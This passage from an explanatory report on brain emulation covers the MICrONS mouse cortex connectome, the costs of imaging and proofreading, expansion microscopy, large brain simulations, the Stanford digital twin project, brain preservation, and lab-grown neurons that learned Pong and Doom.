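After its virtual fly, Eon Systems planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, in a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole. The MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) consortium, which began work in 2016, produced the map.

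### One cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue along with the firing of all its neurons. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present data from a single mouse that come close to what Crick thought impossible.

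The researchers first recorded activity, using calcium imaging of the mouse's excitatory neurons. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched clips from films, sports footage and virtual scenes, in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons, but only about 8,000 per session on average, so they never recorded all of them at once. They recorded no inhibitory neurons, and their frame rate of 6 to 10 images a second was too slow to show individual spikes.

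The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where staff removed the same piece of cortex and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices for six months and produced two petabytes of images. Software traced the cells and detected 524 million synapses. Researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 96% of the detected synapses were real and that the software had missed 11% of the true ones.

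The volume contains about 120,000 neurons. By September 2024, proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 of them, or 1.2%, and many of those axons were still incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues report over 1,700 by January 2025, still below 1.5%. The software did much better with dendrites, the short branches that collect signals, and assigned about 99% of their inputs to the right cell without human help. So once proofreaders have corrected an axon, researchers can identify most of the neurons it connects to. For one neuron that Bae and colleagues examined, about three quarters of its 1,412 output synapses led to an identifiable cell, and the rest ended on loose fragments.

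### Similar neurons connect to each other

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to ask whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. They trained an artificial neural network to predict each recorded neuron's response to a video, then used this digital twin to estimate how the neurons would respond to 250 new clips, far more than they could have shown the mouse.

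Researchers compared the responses of 148 neurons that had proofread axons with those of 4,811 neurons that received their signals. As a control, they used neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of an axon but did not form a synapse with it. Connected pairs of neurons responded more alike than these unconnected pairs, both within and between cortical layers and visual areas.

The digital twin also let researchers separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to travel near neurons that were similar to their own in both respects. But among the neurons an axon passed closely, only similarity in what the two neurons responded to made a synapse more likely.

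Synapses between similar neurons were also larger, as expected if neurons that are active together strengthen their connections (Hebbian plasticity). Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network to classify images to see whether learning could create such a pattern. Similar units in the network became more strongly connected during training, and removing those connections harmed its performance more than removing random ones of the same strength.

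These results are evidence that a map of the cortex contains traces of what its neurons do, and perhaps of what they have learned. But the correlation between synapse size and similarity was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. That relationship is too weak for a modeller to work out what a particular neuron does. And because the map shows one mouse at one moment, researchers cannot tell from it whether similar neurons became connected or connected neurons became similar.

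### From slices to a finished map

Mapping a whole mouse brain would mean repeating the MICrONS procedure more than 400 times, and every step has its own difficulties.

The cutting has to be almost perfect, because the software cannot trace cells through several missing slices in a row. For MICrONS, people watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days so they could stop it before it ruined a run of slices. They still had to change the knife partway through, which divided the images into two parts, and proofreaders have worked only on the larger one.

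At the rate of the MICrONS project, its five microscopes would need more than 200 years to image a whole mouse brain. A newer project led by the Allen Institute aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two microscopes that each scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 such microscopes could image an entire mouse brain in five years, although scaling up in simple proportion gives about 90.

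The software then has to follow each neuron through the images, and folds and cracks in the slices cause most of its errors. In the MICrONS data, it fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects, nearly all of which researchers have since separated. Tracing tools have improved. For the male fly's connectome, Google used a generative AI model to hide the seams between blocks of tissue so that later programs mostly didn't have to account for them, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). A newer system called PATHFINDER traces neurons faster and more accurately, but people still have to correct errors, as Tempo.com's *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (2026) reports.

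Proofreading a mouse's axons takes far longer than proofreading a fly's. The longest excitatory axon that the MICrONS proofreaders traced runs for 18.9 millimetres inside a block little more than a millimetre wide. An axon needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week when extending axons. That is between about a day and two and a half weeks per axon. If the average were one week, the 120,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre would take about 2,400 person-years, and a whole brain about 1.4 million. The fly's brain, with slightly more neurons than the cubic millimetre, took 33. (Most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, not the cortex, and might need more or less work.)

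Zanichelli and colleagues give two different accounts of what proofreading costs. In one place they put it at over 95% of a project's cost, based on a 2023 source. Elsewhere they write that the latest AI methods have cut important errors by a factor of ten or more, which would make proofreading about as expensive as imaging. If the second account is right, a fully corrected cubic millimetre is now affordable. But nobody has yet shown that these methods work as well across an entire mammalian brain, where an axon may run from one end to the other.

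Storage is a more predictable problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points. A mouse brain, rounded up to 500 cubic millimetres, would contain 5 × 10¹⁷. At two bytes per point, the images would fill 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte, about 500 times the MICrONS data. One compression method can shrink such images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, reducing the total to as little as about 8 petabytes. Compression would not make the finished map any easier to search or analyse.

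Even a finished map from electron microscopes would lack most of the molecular information a modeller needs, such as the receptors at each synapse and the ion channels in each cell.

### Swollen tissue and protein barcodes

Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue and keeps its molecular labels, could help show the missing molecules and speed up imaging. If the tissue expands 16 times in each direction, a light microscope can distinguish details 16 times smaller. One team has mapped more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain.

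With a method called LICONN, researchers expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons densely. They imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. One such microscope would need over 300 years to image a whole mouse brain, although light microscopes are cheap enough for a laboratory to run many at once. Another system, ExA-SPIM, can image an entire expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per colour and costs about $175,000 to $250,000 to build, but its resolution is much too coarse to trace every neuron.

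Protein barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, developed a method called PRISM in which viruses deliver the genes for 18 proteins into the brain. Each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins, which fill the whole cell and serve as its barcode. Researchers stain the expanded tissue for the proteins in several rounds and read the barcode at each point. If an axon disappears and a fragment with the same barcode appears a few hundred micrometres away, the software can infer that they belong to one neuron.

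In a test on mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations, so many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would have to share a barcode. This matters little if those neurons are far apart, but long axons from different regions run side by side, and some could be confused.

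The PRISM test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. In late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described the approach as unproven at scale, and the male fly's connectome, published in September 2026, was still made with electron microscopes. Researchers have separately used expansion microscopy to image whole brains quickly, to trace neurons densely and to match fragments by barcode. Mapping a mouse connectome would require doing all three together.

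### What $100 a neuron implies

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. For recent work on larval zebrafish, they estimate about $100 per neuron. Mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost about $1.2 trillion at the worm rate and $7 billion at the zebrafish rate.

Even $7 billion could be too low with current methods, because a mouse's neurons are larger and more intricate than a young zebrafish's, and proofreaders have not finished the zebrafish maps. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and about $1 billion. To map every neuron within that range, researchers would have to reduce the cost per neuron to about $14 at the upper end and less than $1.50 at the lower end.

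There is some evidence that costs are moving in that direction. A Harvard-led project set out to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus with a budget of $33 million. At that price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.5 billion. This estimate is based on the project's plan rather than its results. Changes in American research funding in early 2025 seem to have affected the project, although the technical work appears to be continuing.

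### Three ways to model a cortex without its wiring

Modellers have built simulations without a complete map. The Blue Brain Project, which worked on rats, used statistical rules to generate the missing connections. Its team placed model neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual cortex at realistic densities and gave each one detailed branches and ion channels. The software marked possible connections wherever an axon came close enough to a dendrite, then removed most of them until the number of synapses matched measurements from real tissue. The largest recent version, from 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

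The model's spontaneous activity resembles that of a living rat, and the team reproduced several laboratory experiments in it. But Ding and colleagues found that neurons that respond alike form more synapses than their positions predict. A network that connects neurons mainly by closeness would not reproduce this pattern. Some of the tests were also odd, because the team simulated whisker movements even though the model represents a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers.

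The Allen Institute based its models on measurements from the mouse's visual cortex. A 2020 version has about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones that keep the edge of the column from behaving unnaturally. The modellers estimated the connections from many experiments, then adjusted them until the firing of each layer matched electrode recordings. Other studies later confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the visual cortex is wired. But in 2023 researchers found that the electric currents in the model did not match those in living mice. To correct this, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

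In 2025 the institute took part in a simulation of the mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation was an advance in scale, but its connections cannot be a copy of any one animal's, because nobody has mapped an entire mouse cortex. The cortex is also only part of the brain, with about 8.6 million neurons, or 12% of the mouse's total.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than the supercomputer suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain of simple model neurons would need about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ operations a second), which a single modern AI chip can supply. It would also need one to two terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven of the largest such chips. Those chips would have to exchange signals quickly enough, and whether they could depends on the wiring.

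Digital twins are built from recordings of neural activity instead of wiring diagrams. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to videos. One part estimates what reaches the mouse's eye, another accounts for the mouse's behaviour, and a shared core learns features of the videos that help predict responses across neurons. A final part learns how much each feature contributes to each recorded neuron's response. Because the core can be reused, modelling a new mouse requires much less recording than modelling the first ones did. Ding and colleagues used a twin of this kind.

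Such a twin predicts the activity of particular neurons in a particular mouse, which neither the Blue Brain Project nor the Allen Institute attempted. It does not copy the connections between those neurons, so researchers could not use it to predict the effect of cutting a single synapse.

In December 2026, ITHome, a Chinese technology outlet, reported on a much looser kind of twin. Exin, a start-up in San Francisco, connected the AI model Claude Opus 5 to a single mouse for three nights. The mouse was in a virtual-reality chamber, and the agent received data on the mouse's brain waves, muscle signals and movements, along with video from above. The agent chose what to show on four screens and what sounds to play, within limits that ruled out flashing likely to cause seizures. In each trial, it predicted the mouse's reaction, ran the experiment, compared the result with its prediction and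 updated its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night.

Exin's chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, said on social media that the predictions improved every night, but that it was still hard to predict single responses or generalise to new kinds of stimulus. No peer-reviewed paper supports his account. Exin's twin might become a good model of how this mouse reacts to sights and sounds, but brain waves combine the signals of very many neurons, so the twin contains almost no information about individual neurons. We may learn more from the result about how AI agents can run experiments than about copying brains.

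| Model | What it covers | Where its connections come from | What it copies from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex | Rules about closeness and density | Nothing specific to one animal |
| Allen Institute column | 231,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex | Estimates from many experiments | Nothing specific to one animal |
| Fugaku simulation | The whole mouse cortex | Estimates, since no full map exists | Nothing specific to one animal |
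| Visual cortex twin | Tens of thousands of recorded neurons | Training of an artificial network | Each neuron's responses to videos |
| Exin's twin | Brain waves, muscles and movement | It has no model of the wiring | Overall reactions to sights and sounds |

None of these models copies an individual's wiring. The MICrONS map records one animal's wiring, but it is not a simulation, and most of its axons still contain errors.

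### Learned wiring and unrecorded neurons

More money and time could solve some of these problems, since a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and so needs more microscopes and proofreading. But a mouse also differs from a fly in ways that a larger budget would not address.

More of a mouse's wiring is learned than a fly's. Experience changes the connections in the mouse's cortex, so modellers cannot safely assume, as they did for the fly's visual system, that neurons of the same type behave alike. Even genetically identical mice raised in the same conditions develop lasting differences in how anxious, curious or sociable they are. Researchers would therefore need maps of several mice to learn which connections vary, and they could not, as they have with worms, fill a gap in one animal's map with data from another.

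Researchers also cannot record all of a mouse's neurons. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recording, of about a million neurons at two images a second, covers less than 2% of the brain. Electrodes reach deeper but record far fewer neurons. Substances that make living tissue more transparent may help somewhat, but Zanichelli and colleagues know of no foreseeable technology that would record the entire brain fast enough. The one possible exception they see is tiny implanted sensors, which remain speculative.

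A collaboration of 22 laboratories has come closest to covering the whole brain, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in 2026. The researchers trained mice to move a circle to the centre of a screen by turning a small wheel, and rewarded them with a drop of sweetened water. Sometimes the circle was so faint that the mice had to rely on what had happened before. The researchers recorded about 620,000 neurons in 279 brain areas, but they had to combine data from 139 mice, with an average of about 4,500 neurons each, so the result is a general picture of how mouse brains make this decision, not a recording of any one brain.

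They also found activity related to the decision across almost the entire brain, including areas that neuroscientists had associated only with movement. This makes it hard to reproduce a mouse's behaviour by modelling one region, however well. Even a perfect copy of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex would depend on signals from millions of neurons outside it, which the modeller would have to invent.

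MICrONS is the best dataset so far for testing whether modellers can infer what a mammal's unrecorded neurons do from their structure, because researchers can predict a neuron's responses from its shape and connections and compare the predictions with recordings. The test is still incomplete because the dataset has no recordings of inhibitory neurons and few fully traced axons. A method that passed would also have to work in the other 99.8% of the brain, with far fewer recordings to check it against.

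## The human brain: what a scan and a running copy would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain, and is about 2,700 times as large by volume. According to the University of Warwick, a complete synapse-level map of a human brain is far beyond what is technically and economically feasible today. But we can estimate what a scan and a running model would need by scaling up from smaller brains.

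### The largest mapped sample

In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published electron microscope images of a piece of human temporal cortex that surgeons had removed during an epilepsy operation. The piece is 170 micrometres thick, has a volume of about 1.05 cubic millimetres and contains about 16,000 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their 2025 report, people had fully proofread 104 of those neurons, or 0.65%.

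The report gives two figures for the sample's share of the brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. A human brain is about 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1 million to 1.4 million cubic millimetres. One cubic millimetre is therefore between 0.00007% and 0.0001% of the brain, so 0.00007% is about right and 0.000001% is too small by a factor of 70 to 100.

The mouse sample has about the same volume but contains 120,000 neurons, more than seven times as many, so researchers have to image much more tissue per neuron in the human cortex. Many axons and dendrites also extend beyond a slab this thin, and even perfect proofreading would not show where they lead.

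Five electron microscopes took six months to image the mouse sample. At that speed, they would need about 600,000 years for a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. X-ray imaging is much faster. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a whole brain in a little over two years. Its target resolution of 0.3 micrometres, however, would show cells and long fibres but not synapses.

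One proposal combines X-ray imaging with expansion microscopy. Expanding the tissue ten times in each direction would improve the resolution to about 30 nanometres but multiply the volume by 1,000. The scan would then take over 2,000 years at the current speed, or about 190 years at the speed SYNAPSE hopes to reach.

### A worked example for 86 billion neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron in real time takes 300,000 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They assume simple model neurons, either undivided or split into five compartments. If a human neuron needs the same, multiplying these figures by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives the processing and memory needed for a whole brain. This example uses the Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 AI processor with 288 gigabytes of memory.

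| Requirement | Assumption | Total for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 0.3 to 4 million operations a second per neuron | 26 to 344 petaflops (2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) |
| Memory | 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |
| Chips to hold the model | 288 gigabytes per chip, all of it usable | About 4,500 to 9,000 |
| Raw images | One point every 10 nanometres, 2 bytes per point | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
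| Cost of the map | $100 per neuron, as for larval zebrafish | $8.6 trillion |

The memory estimate is probably too low. The human neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, and the whole brain has somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The 2008 roadmap allowed 8 petabytes for 1,000 trillion connections, or 8 bytes each. At that rate the neocortex would need 1.3 petabytes, as much as the table's lower estimate for the entire brain. A brain at the top of the synapse range would need the full 8 petabytes, or about 28,000 chips.

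The images would take up about a million times as much space as the running model. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes. The total is as much data as the images of 2,000 to 2,800 mouse brains. The best compression method tested on such images could reduce the total to between 16 and 22 exabytes. Researchers could also delete the images of each region after tracing it, but then they couldn't go back to look for something they had missed.

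Schons thinks recent advances make it possible to map a mouse brain for $100 million, or about $1.43 per neuron. At that price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. But imaging costs depend more on volume than on the number of neurons, and scaling by volume gives about $270 billion.

Schons writes that PATHFINDER, the improved tracing software behind his estimate, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, so the software would have to run on very many machines in parallel.

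### Why memory and communication limit the model

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does. At 0.1 petaflops per chip, enough for a mouse brain, about 260 to 3,400 chips could do the arithmetic for a human brain, but holding the model in memory would take 4,500 to 9,000.

A simple model synapse may need just one addition. But whenever a neuron fires, the computer has to find all its outgoing synapses, read their strengths from memory and deliver the signal to each receiving neuron. The receiving neurons may be stored far apart, so the processor can spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

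Many of the signals also have to travel between chips, which is slower than moving data within one. Engineers can reduce this traffic by putting strongly connected neurons on the same chip, but they need to know the wiring to do it well.

With more detailed neurons, the limiting resource would be processing speed rather than memory. The roadmap's level 5, which adds ion channels and many compartments, needs 10²² operations a second but only 10,000 terabytes of memory. About 35,000 chips could hold that model, but at 0.1 petaflops each, it would take 100 million to run it in real time. With only 35,000 chips, simulating one second of brain activity would take about 48 minutes. At level 6, which adds chemical concentrations, 3.5 million chips could hold the model, but running it in real time would take 100 billion.

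The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need about one entire data centre. That seems reasonable if the neurons are modelled simply, but a level 6 model would need far more. Nobody knows which level is necessary. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student in brain mapping at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means for a brain model.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

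The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and originally aimed to simulate a human brain. Many neuroscientists objected that this was premature, and the project moved towards brain atlases, shared data and software, which researchers can now use through a service called EBRAINS. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the project's whole-brain simulation tools were based on a program called The Virtual Brain, which models populations of neurons instead of single cells. This corresponds to level 3 in the roadmap.

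In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Feng and colleagues in China report simulating a network on the scale of a human brain, with 86 billion individual spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics processors. Their software assigns each neuron to a processor and routes signals through as few connections between processors as possible. To check the system's calculations, they inserted a small separate network into the simulation and compared its activity with that of the same network on an ordinary computer.

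The simulation ran much more slowly than a brain. When the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, one second of activity took 65 seconds to compute. At 30 times a second, it took 118.8 seconds because there were more spikes to deliver. The firing rate had more than quadrupled but the running time had less than doubled, so much of that time did not depend on the number of spikes.

The model has the right number of neurons but far too few synapses. It averages about 560 synapses per neuron, and the total is less than a third of the estimate for the neocortex alone.

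A more basic problem is that the platform's structure is based on scans that can show roughly how strongly two regions are connected, but not which neurons in them connect. *Digital Twin Brain*, which describes the same platform, lists these scans as MRI, diffusion imaging (which shows the direction of nerve fibre bundles) and PET. In the human cortex sample, one cubic millimetre contained about 16,000 neurons. Modellers who know only the average properties of such a volume have to use rules to generate its internal wiring.

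The simulation therefore lacks the accurate connectome that Zanichelli and colleagues require for even a minimal emulation. They describe such projects as feasibility tests, and this one shows that a large cluster of processors can run a network of this size. It would be a mistake to expect anything like human thought from the simulation, even if it ran in real time.

The platform can also fit the model to recordings of a living brain, a process called data assimilation. This makes the model's activity more realistic but does not show that its wiring is right.

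### Recording from a living human brain

A human emulation would also need recordings from people, to set the properties of its neurons and to check its predictions. The optical methods that record single neurons in mice usually require genetic changes to brain cells, so researchers cannot currently use them in people. Instead, they rely on electrodes, mostly in patients who already need surgery or have volunteered for trials of brain implants.

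In one study, researchers inserted Neuropixels probes into the brains of eight patients during operations. They isolated 596 neurons in total, up to about 100 at a time, and usually recorded for 10 to 20 minutes. Other teams have used these probes to find neurons that respond to particular speech sounds or represent the meanings of words. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can record for much longer during everyday life, but it samples only a tiny part of the brain.

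Researchers also cannot switch chosen neurons on or off in a living person as they can in a worm or a mouse. Magnetic stimulation and implanted electrodes affect large groups of cells. Researchers can experiment on single cells in living slices of brain tissue removed during surgery. These experiments could show how different types of human neuron respond to an electric current, but not how they behave in a whole brain.

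Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, sees promise in methods that use a connectome and existing knowledge of a circuit's function to infer what its neurons do. She says the challenge is to make these methods work for a whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most of the circuits do. Brown adds that there isn't even a complete list of the human brain's circuits.

### Stanford's digital twin

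In November 2026, Stanford University launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which will try to model the human brain without opening the skull. Its researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Chan reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

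The team will combine two kinds of scan. A powerful MRI scanner measures blood flow and oxygen with a resolution of about a millimetre, but blood responds too slowly to show the timing of neural activity. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, with millisecond timing, but locates the activity only roughly. In the first experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced.

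The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model constrained by both kinds of scan and by people's behaviour could reach a higher resolution than either scan alone, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". If so, researchers could avoid much of the difficulty of putting electrodes in people.

This hypothesis may hold for small patches of cortex, but it seems very unlikely to hold for individual neurons. A measurement from a cubic millimetre combines the activity of thousands of cells, and many different patterns of firing would produce the same scan. Zanichelli and colleagues say non-invasive methods lack the detail needed for emulation. The team plans to test its model on conditions it was not trained on and on other groups' data. Electrode recordings from surgical patients would be a particularly good test because they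 could show whether the extra detail in the model is real.

The researchers also want to predict what would happen if a doctor stimulated part of a diseased brain. A model that predicts ordinary activity well can still get this wrong, because scans of people doing tasks mostly show correlations.

Meta, Neuralink and others are working on similar models of human or mouse brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it. Bing Brunton, who worked on the worm-controlled fly, and Patrick Mineault debated this question in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. They also debated whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body.

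Even if Stanford's model predicts activity very accurately, it will not be an emulation, because nobody will have measured the wiring of the participants' brains. It may not strictly be a digital twin either, because Stanford plans to train it across many people. Ruohan Zhang, an AI researcher at Warwick, says a digital twin brain represents a specific individual and stays connected to that person's brain through data.

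### What preservation would have to keep

Copying a particular person would first require preserving their brain well enough for a scan that might take years. The preserved brain would have to retain whatever physical differences distinguish one person's long-term memories from another's, but not the electrical activity of its last moments.

The wiring between neurons is the most obvious candidate for how the brain stores memories, and chemical fixation can preserve it. But if memories also depend on the strength of each synapse, the preserved tissue must also retain a record of that strength, perhaps in the synapse's size or the number and type of its receptors. The ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires may matter as well. A method could therefore produce excellent electron microscope images and still lose part of a memory by washing out or altering the relevant molecules.

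Preservation can change tissue without destroying the information in it. If tissue shrinks by a known amount, for example, software can correct for it. Information is permanently lost when two synapses that differed in the living brain become indistinguishable in the preserved one. Researchers could test for this by measuring synapses in living tissue, preserving it, and checking whether they can still tell strong synapses from weak ones. A more demanding test would be to train animals on different tasks, preserve their brains, and ask someone who does not know which animal learned which task to work it out from the brains.

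Preserving a whole human brain quickly enough is also difficult. Brain cells start to deteriorate soon after blood stops flowing, and fixative soaks slowly into a large organ. In laboratory animals, researchers usually pump the fixative through the blood vessels at the time of death. Surgeons can hand over a small piece of human cortex for immediate fixation, but a whole human brain can only come from someone who has died, often after an illness that damaged the brain or its blood vessels.

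In a 2025 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, most of the participating neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. They disagreed about which physical details store those strengths and whether anyone could recover memories from a preserved brain. The survey is evidence that the idea is not fringe, but it measures opinion, and experiments have not settled the question.

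Artificial general intelligence would not depend on preserving any of these memories, since a species-generic emulation could learn once it was running. Its makers could tolerate some damage to the original brain's memories and might combine data from several brains, but they would have to preserve or reconstruct the structures that make learning possible.

The Allen Institute thinks human emulation is probably a few decades away, and Schons finds it plausible that people reading his essay today will live to see it. The typical neuroscientist in the survey expected it considerably later, after emulations of a worm and a mouse. Schons sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years, but the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15.

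## Human neurons grown on chips and in mice

An emulated human brain is probably decades away, but laboratories already grow living human neurons and connect them to computers. Researchers in organoid intelligence try to get brain organoids connected in this way to learn and compute. Many researchers use flat layers of neurons instead, and some call the whole field "synthetic biological intelligence". Living cells already have the ion channels, neuropeptides and plasticity that modellers struggle to reproduce. But the cells grown in laboratories are not wired like a brain, and so far they have learned only very simple tasks.

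### Growing the neurons and connecting them

Biologists usually start with a donor's skin or blood cells and reprogram them into stem cells, which can become almost any type of cell. They then use chemical signals to direct the stem cells to become neurons. To grow an organoid that resembles the cortex, biologists first block two signalling pathways so that the cells begin to form neural tissue, according to *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids*. They then add growth factors that keep the young cells dividing, and later add others that help the neurons mature. The tissue organises itself into a mixture of excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and glia.

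To make a flat culture, researchers spread neurons over a chip covered with tiny electrodes, and the neurons connect to one another over the following weeks. When cells near an electrode fire, the electrode picks up the voltage change. A pulse from the same electrode can make nearby cells fire. This is a crude way to communicate with a network. The CL1, a machine sold by the Australian company Cortical Labs, has about 60 usable electrodes for at least 200,000 neurons, or about one for every 3,300.

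Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe one step of such a system as

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is information about a task, such as the position of a ball. The encoder e turns it into electrical pulses, b is the cells' response, and the decoder d turns that response into an action y. In a feedback loop, the action changes what the cells sense next, and the software may also send extra pulses depending on how well the action worked.

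The system can get better at its task through a change in any of the three functions. If the useful change is in b, the cells have learned, but if it is in e or d, conventional software has learned and the cells may only be passing signals along.

Some researchers train only the decoder, a method known as reservoir computing. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains that the tissue turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity, which a separate program learns to interpret. Brainoware, a peer-reviewed system from 2023, used a brain organoid in this way to tell speakers apart by their voices. This result shows that the organoid's activity carries information about the sound, but the trained decoder does much of the recognising.

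### DishBrain and Pong

The best-known evidence that the cells themselves can learn comes from *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed paper mostly from Cortical Labs and Australian universities. It describes DishBrain, a system that connected about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

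Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. Which electrode pulsed depended on the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, gave further information about its position. The software read activity in other areas of the culture, using some areas to move the paddle up and others to move it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

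Neurons in a dish have no obvious reason to prefer hitting a ball. Kagan and colleagues based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity in ways that avoid misses, because misses lead to unpredictable input.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen, across 239 sessions with playing cultures and 160 control sessions. In the controls, the chip held only nutrient liquid, a culture moved the paddle without any information about the ball, or software moved the paddle at random. Only the playing cultures improved, and by the end their average rallies were longer than those of every control group.

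The cells seem to have learned something, but they did not become good at Pong. Their improvement had a t-statistic of 10.44 for human cells and 6.15 for mouse cells. Dividing by the square root of the number of sessions gives rough effect sizes of 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations. These are probably overestimates. The sessions came from only 11 human and 9 mouse cultures, so they were not independent, and the human cultures started worse than most of the controls, which left them more room to improve. At the end, the human cultures had significantly more rallies of over three hits than the random paddle, but not significantly more than the other two control groups.

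In a second experiment, the researchers varied the feedback. When they replaced the stimulation after hits and misses with silence, or let the ball keep bouncing after a miss, the cultures did not improve significantly during a session. This result fits the theory, though Kagan and colleagues call their evidence for it inconclusive. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the fast, regular pulses after a hit strengthen whichever synapses are active, while the irregular pulses after a miss disrupt them.

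The encoding and decoding rules stayed the same during play, so the improvement had to come from the cells. But the cultures seemed to relearn the game in every new session. The researchers suggest this is because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. That explanation is doubtful, since many neuroscientists think the cortex stores memories for years.

They also call DishBrain the first demonstration of goal-directed behaviour in neurons outside an animal, which is debatable. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* reviews earlier work in which cultured neurons learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable by controlling its pitch and roll.

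The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more trouble. Kagan and colleagues define it as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use the word for the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, which the experiment did not test. An email filter that learns to recognise spam might also be sentient by the paper's definition, if incoming messages count as sensory impressions.

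### Who learned to play Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the play as clumsy, with frequent deaths in the game. The evidence consists of the video and the developer's notes, with no peer-reviewed paper.

Doom is far more complicated than Pong, and the setup for playing it relies far more on software. In Sean Cole's *doom-neuron*, an artificial neural network processes the screen and learns which pulses to send to the cells. A second network, the decoder, then turns the cells' spikes into movements and shots. Both networks train through reinforcement learning.

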